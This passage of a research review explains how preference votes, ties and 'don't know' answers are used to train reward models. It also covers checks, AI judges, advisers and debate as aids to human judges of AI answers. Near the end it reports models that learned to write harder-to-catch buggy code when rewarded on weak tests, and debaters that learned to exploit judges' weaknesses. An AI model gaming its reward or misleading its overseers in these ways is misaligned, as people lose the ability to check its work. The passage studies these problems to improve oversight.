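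*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) counted a tie as half a win for each response, but only when both were good. Annotators marked AI-generated videos as "pass" or "fail", and two passes counted as a tie. Without such ties, a reward model can score a few good videos far above other good ones, and a video generator may then learn to copy whatever quirk earned the higher scores. Two fails didn't count as a tie, because one video may be much worse than the other. "Both are bad" votes raise the same problem, since two wrong answers to a tax question, such as 22.61 and 6.26 euros, may not be equally wrong.

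Whether developers discard or split ties may make little difference. *RENEW* (2026) tried both on three simulated puzzle tasks, with a program in place of human voters, and found small differences that favoured neither option consistently.

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied about 160,000 real votes from three Arena datasets, of which 30% to 40% were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the two models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the update after draws made predictions 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, even though draws were still among the results being predicted. Skipping the same number of updates at random had no such effect. But these were ratings of whole models, so the result may not apply to reward models, which score individual responses.

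### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas

Two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Both use the strength of a response, λ = e^r, where r is its score. Rao and Kupper published theirs in 1967:

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B)

P(B wins) = λ_B / (λ_B + νλ_A)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / [(λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A)]

Here λ_A and λ_B are the strengths of the two responses, and ν (at least 1) sets how readily people call a tie. At ν = 1 there are no ties and the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. Rao and Kupper reasoned that people can't perceive very small differences and so call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, the natural logarithm of ν.

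Suppose Response A has strength 3, Response B has strength 1, and ν is 2:

- A wins with probability 3 / (3 + 2 × 1) = 0.60.
- B wins with probability 1 / (1 + 2 × 3) = 0.14.
- They tie with probability (4 − 1) × 3 × 1 / (5 × 7) = 0.26.

Davidson's formula from 1970 is slightly different:

P(A wins) = λ_A / D

P(B wins) = λ_B / D

P(tie) = 2ν_D√(λ_Aλ_B) / D

where D = λ_A + λ_B + 2ν_D√(λ_Aλ_B)

D makes the three probabilities add to 1, and ν_D (at least 0) again sets how common ties are. Davidson wanted the ratio of wins to losses to depend only on the strengths. A response with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times as often as it loses, however many ties there are, compared with 4.2 times as often in the Rao–Kupper example.

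This affects what happens when a developer discards ties. The true score gap between strengths of 3 and 1 is 1.10. The table shows the gap that a developer would estimate from unlimited votes, with both formulas set so that equally strong responses tie a third of the time (ν = 2 and ν_D = 0.5):

| What the developer does with ties | Estimated gap if voters follow Rao–Kupper | Estimated gap if voters follow Davidson |
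|---|---|---|
| Discards them | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| Counts half a win each way | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Uses the formula that voters follow | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The stronger response gets the higher score whether ties are discarded or split, so the choice affects only the size of the gap between the scores. Discarding ties exaggerates the gap if voters follow the Rao–Kupper model but does not distort it if they follow the Davidson model. Splitting ties makes the gap too small under both models.

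### Experiments with ties in training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It trains the language model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and in effect uses the change in their relative probability since the start of training as the score gap.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with each of the two tie formulas. They tested this on translation and summarisation, and no people labelled the ties. For translation, a model wrote 32 versions of each sentence and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst versions became a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores became a tied pair. For summarisation, they used a model already trained with DPO to find the pairs with the smallest score gaps, which served as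 ties.

Ordinary DPO performed worse when its training data also included the tied pairs, with the slightly better response labelled as the winner. Models trained on both clear and tied pairs with either tie formula performed about as well as those trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, but stayed closer to the model they started from.

Models trained with the tie formulas were also better at recognising ties. On new translation pairs, half of them tied, a model trained with ordinary DPO on just the clear pairs identified 87% of the clear pairs but 33% of the ties. A model trained with the Rao–Kupper formula on data that included ties identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties.

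*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) examines what happens when people have to pick a winner in pairs they consider tied. If they choose at random, each tie counts on average as half a win for each answer, which makes the estimated gap between the two answers too small. In the Rao–Kupper example, it falls from 1.10 to 0.99. The gap can shrink by at most log((1 + ν²) / 2ν), which is 0.22 for ν = 2 and 0.96 for ν = 5.

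They then tried to correct for this shrinkage in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has no ties. Excluding ties between the chatbots' answers, a chatbot trained with the correction beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 56% of comparisons according to one AI judge and 54% according to another.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also wanted to train on actual ties but couldn't find a suitable dataset of ties labeled by people, so they used two AI models to label them. One model labeled 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties (about 0.5%), and the other labeled 3,553 (about 2%). Visitors to voting sites call ties far more often, so the models' labels may not resemble people's.

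Researchers trained chatbots on samples with different shares of ties, using either ordinary DPO, which needs a winner for every pair, or a version with the Rao–Kupper formula. The Rao–Kupper version did better as the share of ties rose, and had a clear advantage when the sample contained only ties. DPO starts with every score gap at zero, which already fits a tie perfectly, so a chatbot trained only on ties with the Rao–Kupper formula should hardly change. Its advantage therefore suggests that ordinary DPO made chatbots worse by training them on arbitrary choices. The result provides little evidence about whether chatbots learn anything useful from ties.

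The best evidence with human ties comes from AI-generated video. For Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, professional annotators compared pairs of videos on three qualities and could call a tie on each. The researchers trained one reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula and another with the Rao–Kupper formula (ν = 5), and tested how often each matched human judgements:

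| Quality | Ties included: Bradley–Terry | Ties included: Rao–Kupper | Ties excluded: Bradley–Terry | Ties excluded: Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.3% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Motion | 59.4% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match with the prompt | 53.1% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |

The tie formula helped the reward model recognise ties in visual quality and motion, but it did not help the model pick the winner when people had chosen one. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same formula and setting for a newer video reward model.

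### Margins for responses that are hard to tell apart

Another approach keeps a winner for every pair but requires a smaller score gap when people would probably disagree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested this partly for pairs in which one response is a paraphrase of the other. They subtract a margin m from the score gap in the training penalty:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

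To set the margin m, they asked an AI model, Llama 3, to judge each pair ten times. If all ten judgements agree, m is 1. An 8–2 split gives 0.6 and a 5–5 split gives 0. For a pair whose score gap is 1, the penalty is 0.69 with a margin of 1 and 0.31 with no margin, so training pushes harder to widen the gap when the judgements agree. A margin of 0 doesn't turn the pair into a tie, because the penalty still shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the other's.

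Three people then estimated how ten users would split on each of 150 test pairs. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.63 to 0.65 on the 26 pairs of near-identical responses, which is too small a change to mean much with so few pairs. It rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer.

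The margin measures agreement, which can be high even when everyone is wrong. If all ten judgements favoured the wrong answer, 22.61 euros, and the human voter also chose it, the margin would be 1 and training would raise that answer's score even more.

### Why "don't know" is not a tie

In both tie formulas, a tie is most likely when the responses are equally good and becomes less likely as the difference in quality grows. Voters are most likely to answer "don't know" when they find the question hard, however much the responses differ in quality. For example, if one answer gives a safe dose of a rare medicine and the other a fatal one, most people would not know which is which.

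Suppose 100 people compare those two answers. Ten know the subject and choose the safe dose, and the other 90 answer "don't know". The result depends on how the developer uses those 90 answers:

- If the developer discards them, the safe dose wins all ten votes, so training pushes the scores far apart.
- If each counts as half a win, the safe dose wins by 55 to 45 and its score is only 0.20 higher.
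- If the developer treats them as ties in the Rao–Kupper formula with ν = 2, the gap is about 0.16.

With ν = 2, the Rao–Kupper formula never predicts ties more than a third of the time, and it reaches that maximum only when the scores are equal. Fitting it to 90 ties therefore makes the scores nearly equal. If nobody knew the answer, they would be exactly equal. The reward model would then give the safe and the fatal dose the same score, and a slightly better layout could decide which one the chatbot gives.

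Sometimes "can't tell" does mean that two options are close. *CLARIFY* (2025) asked people to compare clips of simulated robots. The more the robots' performance differed, the more often people found the comparison clear, and the more accurate their choices were. Everything they needed was on the screen, so a large difference was easy to see. Being torn between two kidney patients is similar, which is why using indecision worked so well in the simulations by Flanigan and Si. With factual questions, people may be unable to see even a large difference between two answers.

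Real ties seem to depend partly on the question too. Tang and colleagues had an AI model rate the difficulty of 3,000 Arena prompts, and they found that ties were about 1.4 times as likely on the easiest ones. The gap in overall strength between the two models made almost no difference to how often ties occurred. This doesn't contradict the tie formulas, because a weak model and a strong one can give equally good answers to an easy question. If many people pressed "tie" because they couldn't judge, ties should also be more common on the hardest prompts, but they found no clear sign of this. Unsure voters may have guessed or left without voting.

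### A separate model of who answers

A developer can avoid treating ignorance as equality by using one model for whether a person answers and another for which response they choose:

P(vote for A) = q × σ(r_A − r_B)

P(vote for B) = q × σ(r_B − r_A)

P("don't know") = 1 − q

q is the probability that the person names a winner. It can depend on factors such as the topic or the person's experience, but in this simple version it doesn't depend on the scores. For the medicine question, q is 0.1. The 90 "don't know" answers lower q but don't move the two scores closer together.

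The scores are the same as if the developer had discarded the "don't know" answers. But the second model predicts which other questions people can't judge, so the developer knows where the reward model's scores are based on little human knowledge.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) is an early example of this idea from robotics. In it, a program learned how people want a self-driving car to behave. People compared two simulated drives and then said which feature, such as speed or distance to other cars, mattered most for their choice. If they answered "I don't know" to the second question, the program ignored that question but still learned from the comparison.

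The researchers also gave the program a rule for predicting which questions someone would answer with "I don't know", so that it could avoid them. They tested the program on simulated people and measured how much probability it gave, after 40 questions, to preferences close to the true ones. This probability was about 0.6 when people had to answer every question and 0.8 when they could say "I don't know", but it fell to 0.23 when the program also used the rule to choose questions. The researchers suspected that the rule interacted badly with how the program chose questions.

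So modelling abstention doesn't necessarily help. The rule also assumed that people say "I don't know" when all the features matter about equally, which makes it closer to a model of ties than of missing knowledge.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, apply a two-part model to user actions such as copying a response. In this model, a user copies a response only if they like it and are in a situation where they would copy something. Someone might copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely a line from a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it. Suppose a user likes 80% of responses in a chat but copies only 10% of the ones they like. There is then a 78% chance that they liked a response they didn't copy, so treating that response as a failure would be a mistake.

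Their method estimates together who likes an answer and who acts, and they prove that it recovers people's true preferences on average if both estimates are correct. They tested it on existing ratings, using a program to decide which ones would lead to a copy, so we don't yet know how well it handles real users. A "don't know" button makes the problem easier because it directly records that someone chose not to answer.

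### When discarding "don't know" answers is safe

Discarding "don't know" answers is harmless if people abstain for reasons unrelated to which response is right or which one they would have chosen. Suppose 100 people would split 70 to 30 between two responses to a tax question, but half of each group abstains because they don't want to think about tax. That leaves 35 votes to 15, which is still a 70 to 30 split. The developer has fewer votes but gets the same score gap on average. Statisticians call such missing answers "ignorable" because, as *Discrete Choice Models for Nonmonotone Nonignorable Missing Data* (2016) explains, researchers can analyse the rest without modelling why some are missing.

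The result becomes biased if abstention depends on which response is right. Suppose each pair contains a response that sounds familiar and one that sounds strange, and each kind is right half of the time. If forced to choose, people would pick the right response 80% of the time in both cases. When they can say "don't know", everyone still votes when the familiar response is right. But when the strange one is right, half of the people who would have chosen it lose their nerve and abstain. For 100 people in each case, the votes are:

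| Which response is right | Votes for the familiar response | Votes for the strange response | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar one | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| The strange one | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

A forced choice would have given familiar and strange responses 100 votes each. Discarding the "don't know" answers gives the familiar responses 62.5% of the votes, so the reward model learns to favour familiar-sounding answers even though they are right only half the time. If more than three quarters of the people who would have correctly chosen the strange response answered "don't know" instead, the familiar response would win most of the remaining votes even when it was wrong.

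This kind of selection can also help. In the earlier coat example, the right answer won because mistaken voters abstained much more often than informed ones. The remaining votes didn't represent what the whole group would have chosen, but they were more accurate.

Developers can't easily tell these cases apart from the votes alone, because they can't see how the people who abstained would have voted. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistics of such votes, describes a model that estimates the chance that a comparison is missing alongside the Bradley–Terry scores. But the review warns that researchers may need very many observations to tell whether answers are missing at random.

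Gold labels make this easier because the developer can compare how often people abstain when different kinds of response are right. Suppose people say "don't know" on 10% of pairs in which the longer response is right and on 40% of pairs in which the shorter one is right. If they mostly choose correctly on the remaining pairs, discarding the "don't know" answers will make the reward model favour longer responses.

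## Which comparisons should people be given, and with what help?

A "don't know" button lets voters decide which comparisons to leave out. A developer can also choose beforehand which pairs people see, who judges them, what they judge, or which pairs go to an AI instead. Or the developer can keep the hard pairs and help people check the answers.

### Letting people choose the easier pair

*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "distinguishability query". A person sees two pairs, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then judges only that pair.

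The program also learns from which pair people find easier. It infers that the options in that pair differ more in quality, which a single vote can't show. The method learned faster than earlier methods on tasks where robots learn to move or handle objects, and it helped most on classical control problems, in which a program steers a simple mechanical system.

On factual questions, the success of letting people choose which of two pairs to judge would depend on how well they can tell which answers they know. The voter in the earlier comparison knew the right response in 40% of discriminating pairs and guessed at random in the rest, so they were right 70% of the time overall. If that voter sees two such pairs at a time, they know the right response in at least one of them 64% of the time. If they always choose a pair they know when they can, and guess otherwise, they are right 82% of the time.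 The developer gets only one vote for every two pairs shown, but needs to show about 45% fewer pairs to reach the same certainty.

That assumes voters can always tell which pair they know more about. When they know the answer to only one of the two pairs, they have to pick that pair at least 76% of the time for the developer to learn as much as from having them judge both. If they pick it only 60% of the time, their accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, which doesn't make up for losing half the votes. A pair can also feel easy for a bad reason, such as one response being much better laid out.

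Inferring a large difference in quality from an easy choice is also risky. A program that did so would learn that answers giving the safe and fatal doses of the rare medicine are closer in quality than a clear and a clumsy explanation of the coat's tax.

### Choosing who votes

Developers can hide test questions with gold labels among the others, as Shah and Zhou did, and pay a bonus to annotators who do well. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed this as a game between annotators who choose how hard to work and a company that can't see their effort. They concluded that a good test question has a nearly certain answer and looks like the other questions, so that annotators can't save their effort for the test. In experiments with online workers, such questions revealed people's behaviour better than traditional attention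 checks did.

Questions with obvious answers, though, measure effort much more than knowledge. If annotators have to get at least 15 of 20 test questions right, someone who clicks at random passes about 2% of the time. Someone who gets 95% of easy questions right will almost always pass, even if they choose the wrong response on most of the hard ones.

To test knowledge, the developer needs hard test questions with reliable gold labels. Such questions are expensive to produce, and even experts get some of the answers wrong, as the physics exams showed.

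Developers can also match questions to people's expertise, as Wang and colleagues did when they required a relevant degree for science questions. Suppose an accountant is right on 95% of tax questions and 55% of medical ones, while a nurse is right on 55% of tax questions and 95% of medical ones. If the developer assigns equal numbers of both kinds of question at random, the two are right 75% of the time on average. If each gets only questions in their own subject, they are right 95% of the time. However, matching leaves fewer people to judge each question, and people with the same training may make the same mistakes.

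None of this works well for ordinary users, who write their own prompts and have no obligation to answer test questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest a way to check them without any. The chatbot takes one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, and the developer tracks how often each user prefers the stronger model:

P(vote for the stronger model) = 0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5)

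Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (clicks at random) to 1 (fully attentive). If μ is 70%, a fully attentive user votes for the stronger model 70% of the time, and one who clicks at random does so 50% of the time. The developer keeps only the votes of users who seem attentive. In Cai and Li's experiments, this filtering improved the models trained on the votes.

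The developer has to get μ from another source, because a user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 60%, or mostly careless (η = 0.2) if μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest that experts could estimate μ from a few tens of examples. The developer also needs about 49 votes from each user when the preference is 70–30.

More fundamentally, η doesn't separate attention from knowledge. A careful user who can't tell which answer is right will look careless, and a user who votes only on polish will look attentive if the stronger model also writes more polished responses. Because η can't be negative, the formula also can't represent users who tend to prefer wrong answers.

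### Asking about clarity and checking correctness separately

Many people who can't tell whether the tax is 19 euros can still tell which explanation is clearer. A developer could therefore ask them only about clarity and use another method to decide which answer is correct.

For some tasks, a simple program can check whether an answer is correct. As Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, developers already train models with rules that compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run a program against a set of tests. But such rules often can't capture complex preferences, so human judgements remain useful for those.

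A developer can apply the two signals one after the other. If an automatic check first removes the answer of 22.61 euros, people only choose between different explanations of 19 euros. If the developer instead adds the two scores together, being correct must add more than the 1.5 points that voters gave for polish in the earlier example, or a polished wrong answer can still score higher.

This works only where a good check exists. A program can verify the tax on a coat, but not most medical or historical advice. A weak check can also do harm. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two easy tests, it learned to write programs with errors that were harder for people to catch.

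People may also struggle to judge an answer's clarity separately from whether they believe it. Irrelevance led Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers to report more factual errors, and disbelieving an answer could similarly lead people to rate it as less clear. None of the studies here tests whether votes on clarity, combined with a separate check, produce a better reward model than votes on which response is better overall.

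### Sending some questions to an AI judge

A developer can also let an AI judge most cases and send people only those where its confidence is low. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* with 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. The task was to judge whether individual sentences were accurate rather than to compare pairs.

The AI judge searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed with the most common one. The researchers then tried sending people the sentences on which this confidence was 62% or lower:

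| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with a majority of people where it was unsure | 89.3% |

People received 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On these, the majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. So people improved accuracy even though the AI was better overall, but the gain was small because they judged so few sentences. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best result on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

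People never see the sentences on which the AI is confident, so nobody catches its mistakes there. According to the published figures, these sentences contained about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes. To catch such mistakes, a developer would need to send people some of the confident cases as well.

AI judges may also add little if nobody guides them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues further trained a reward model on extra comparisons. Its average test score rose by only 0.1 points when AI judges alone selected these comparisons, but by 2.3 when people selected them. AI judges did 0.9 points better when they first saw similar comparisons that people had labelled.

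### What the model learns about the missing pairs

All of these restrictions can leave out the questions people find hardest. The reward model still has to score responses to those questions once training starts, so it has to extrapolate from the pairs people could judge.

Suppose people judge only easy pairs and always choose correctly, and the correct response shows more steps in 80% of those pairs. A reward model could learn to favour responses with more steps and be right on 80% of similar pairs. But if the correct response shows more steps in only 40% of hard pairs, the model will be wrong on most of them. The usual accuracy test on held-out pairs won't reveal this if those pairs are also easy.

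Reward models can fail in this way when style favours the wrong response. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong responses, one earlier reward model was right 89% of the time when style favoured the right response but only 42% when it favoured the wrong one. Their own model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 97% and 87%, so the problem isn't inevitable.

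RM-Bench doesn't test whether a reward model can extrapolate from questions people can judge to questions they can't. To find out, a developer could train a reward model only on pairs where most people named a winner, then test it with gold labels on pairs where most answered "don't know". None of the studies here does this. Until someone does, having experts judge a random sample of the excluded pairs would be sensible.

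Liu, Zeng and colleagues found comparisons that their reward model got wrong and looked for up to eight similar ones to add to its training. This is almost the opposite of restricting people to easy pairs. It focuses training on the model's weaknesses, but it only helps if someone can label those comparisons correctly.

### Labels made with search and AI tools

The same researchers also tested how much it matters whether annotators can check the answers. People reviewed comparisons under three conditions, and the researchers used the results to train a reward model that started with an average score of 71.0 across several tests:

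| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full procedure required annotators to use a search engine when checking facts and to have an AI run any code. They could also ask AI models for help, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

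The same annotators worked under all three conditions. They judged different comparisons each time so that they couldn't remember their earlier answers. The researchers matched the three sets by type of task and by how objective and controversial the questions were. They also trained a reward model on each set beforehand and found that the scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The starting model and the rest of the training stayed the same.

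The 0.4-point gain is smaller than the 0.6-point difference between the sets, so labels made from the conversation alone may have added nothing. The 3.2-point gain is much too large for that difference to explain. This is good evidence that checking makes human labels more useful for training, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of search from that of AI tools. It also measured the reward model's scores, not how many labels were correct.

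### Advice from one AI

An AI tool can give a person a source or a calculation to check, or just tell them which answer to choose. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how people use such advice. They gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People first answered alone and then talked to an AI that they knew was right most of the time.

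People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the AI. But the AI was right on 75% of the questions, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

People still chose correctly on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong beforehand. In 20 of these cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. An AI that makes consistent mistakes would be harder to catch.

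Half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate on questions where the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73%, compared with 69% for the others).

In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and had about 20 minutes per question to research the AI's answer online. Half also received an AI-written list of things to look up, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. The list didn't help. People with it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% without it and 75% for the AI alone. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

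This doesn't contradict the Skywork result. The freelancers couldn't use AI tools for their research, and they saw the AI's conclusion before they started looking for evidence. The researchers had also changed many of the questions so that people couldn't find the answers by searching for the exact wording.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI had beaten both the AI and people working alone. They found that people probably did well partly because they had knowledge the AI lacked. Someone can get good results by answering the questions they know and copying the AI's answers to the rest, without ever noticing an AI mistake. That advantage shrinks as AI models become more knowledgeable.

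### How an adviser's mistakes spread

The effect of a wrong adviser is clearest in an experiment with claims about COVID-19. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people decide whether a claim was true, discuss it with an AI adviser over three rounds, and decide again. The researchers chose at random which side the adviser argued for:

| Person's first answer | Adviser's side | Right after the discussion |
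|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

About half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it. Since the adviser was wrong about as often as it was right, overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

We can use these figures to estimate what would happen with a better adviser. If people start out right 61.4% of the time, they end up right about 84% of the time when the adviser is right and 38% when it is wrong. If q is the share of questions on which the adviser is right, their final accuracy is:

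0.84q + 0.38(1 − q)

By this estimate, advice makes people more accurate if the adviser is right more than about 52% of the time. But once it is right more than about 70% of the time, people would do better to copy it. For an adviser that is right 75% of the time, the formula predicts 72%, close to the 71% that Recchia and colleagues found. (It assumes that people respond in the same way however reliable the adviser is. In practice, they may trust it more once they know that it is usually right.)

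Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem if everyone gets the same advice. If an AI adviser is right on 75% of questions, the majority of 101 people given its advice would also be right on about 75%, which is no better than asking the adviser directly.

### Two AIs that argue against each other

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. Each debater is meant to expose the other's mistakes. In the coat example, the debater arguing that the tax is 19 euros could point out that taking 22.61 euros off the price leaves 96.39 euros, and that adding 19% to that gives about 114.70 euros, not the 119 on the label. The person can check this with a calculator, but still has to accept that the shop adds the tax to the pre-tax price.

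Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a large benefit from debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People chose between two answers to questions about a story they couldn't read. The debaters had read it, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the text.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used stronger AI models and questions on ten scientific and technological topics. About half of the people began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Rahman and colleagues also tested debate with their COVID claims. In all three studies, researchers compared debate with a single adviser that argued for the right answer about half of the time:

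| Study | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

The first figure in each cell is accuracy without help. In the two newer studies, this figure comes from the same people before the discussion. Khan and colleagues measured it separately.

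Debate worked best in the study where people could trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without trusted quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. Their judges also lacked only information, so quotations may not help a voter who can't follow the reasoning behind an answer.

The 16-point increase that Carro and colleagues found is weaker evidence than it seems. Each of their experiments had only about 100 people, so the final accuracy of 58% isn't clearly better than a coin toss. Accuracy would also rise from 41% to 50% if the debate merely made people drop their beliefs and guess. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65% when the researchers combined people's decisions in a weighted vote.

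Debate may be most useful for people who are unsure. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people who began with little confidence were right 77% of the time after a debate and 56% after talking to one adviser. Carro and colleagues also found that debate helped people more if they began with low confidence. A developer could therefore offer a debate to people who press "don't know", instead of discarding their answers.

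People could still be allowed to abstain after the debate when they are unsure. When Khan and colleagues kept only the decisions in which people were at least 75% confident, they were left with 65% of the questions, but accuracy rose to 94%.

Debate doesn't help if the debaters don't know the answer either. Jain and colleagues gave people short AI arguments for and against the sentences their AI judge was unsure about, but accuracy didn't improve. Carro and colleagues describe similar findings from earlier studies, including one where debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at identifying the right answer.

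Supervision can also work less well when the AI is much more capable than its supervisor. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which debate worked better than other forms of supervision, but all of them, including debate, became less effective as the supervised AI grew stronger.

When Khan and colleagues tested AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Debate improved accuracy because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more. But these debaters had not trained on the judges' decisions. Carro and colleagues report that debaters who did train this way in a newer experiment also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

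### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also help by finding evidence and leaving the conclusion to the person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, in which case there is little point in asking them.

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help on the sentences where their AI judge was unsure. Some people saw only search results and quotations from websites, while others also saw the AI's reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

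Only the search results with selected quotations clearly improved people's overall accuracy. They raised it from 71% without help to 79% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the AI was wrong (64%, compared with 62% without help).

People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, reaching about 85%. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Warnings that the AI could be mistaken didn't prevent this. Search results alone made little difference whether the AI was right or wrong, which suggests that what helped was picking out the relevant quotations.

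When a majority of people with this evidence judged the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI judged the rest, total accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

Practice improved people's accuracy in a further round. The average person working without help was right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The selected evidence no longer made a clear difference to people's accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and those who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did significantly worse than those who worked alone.
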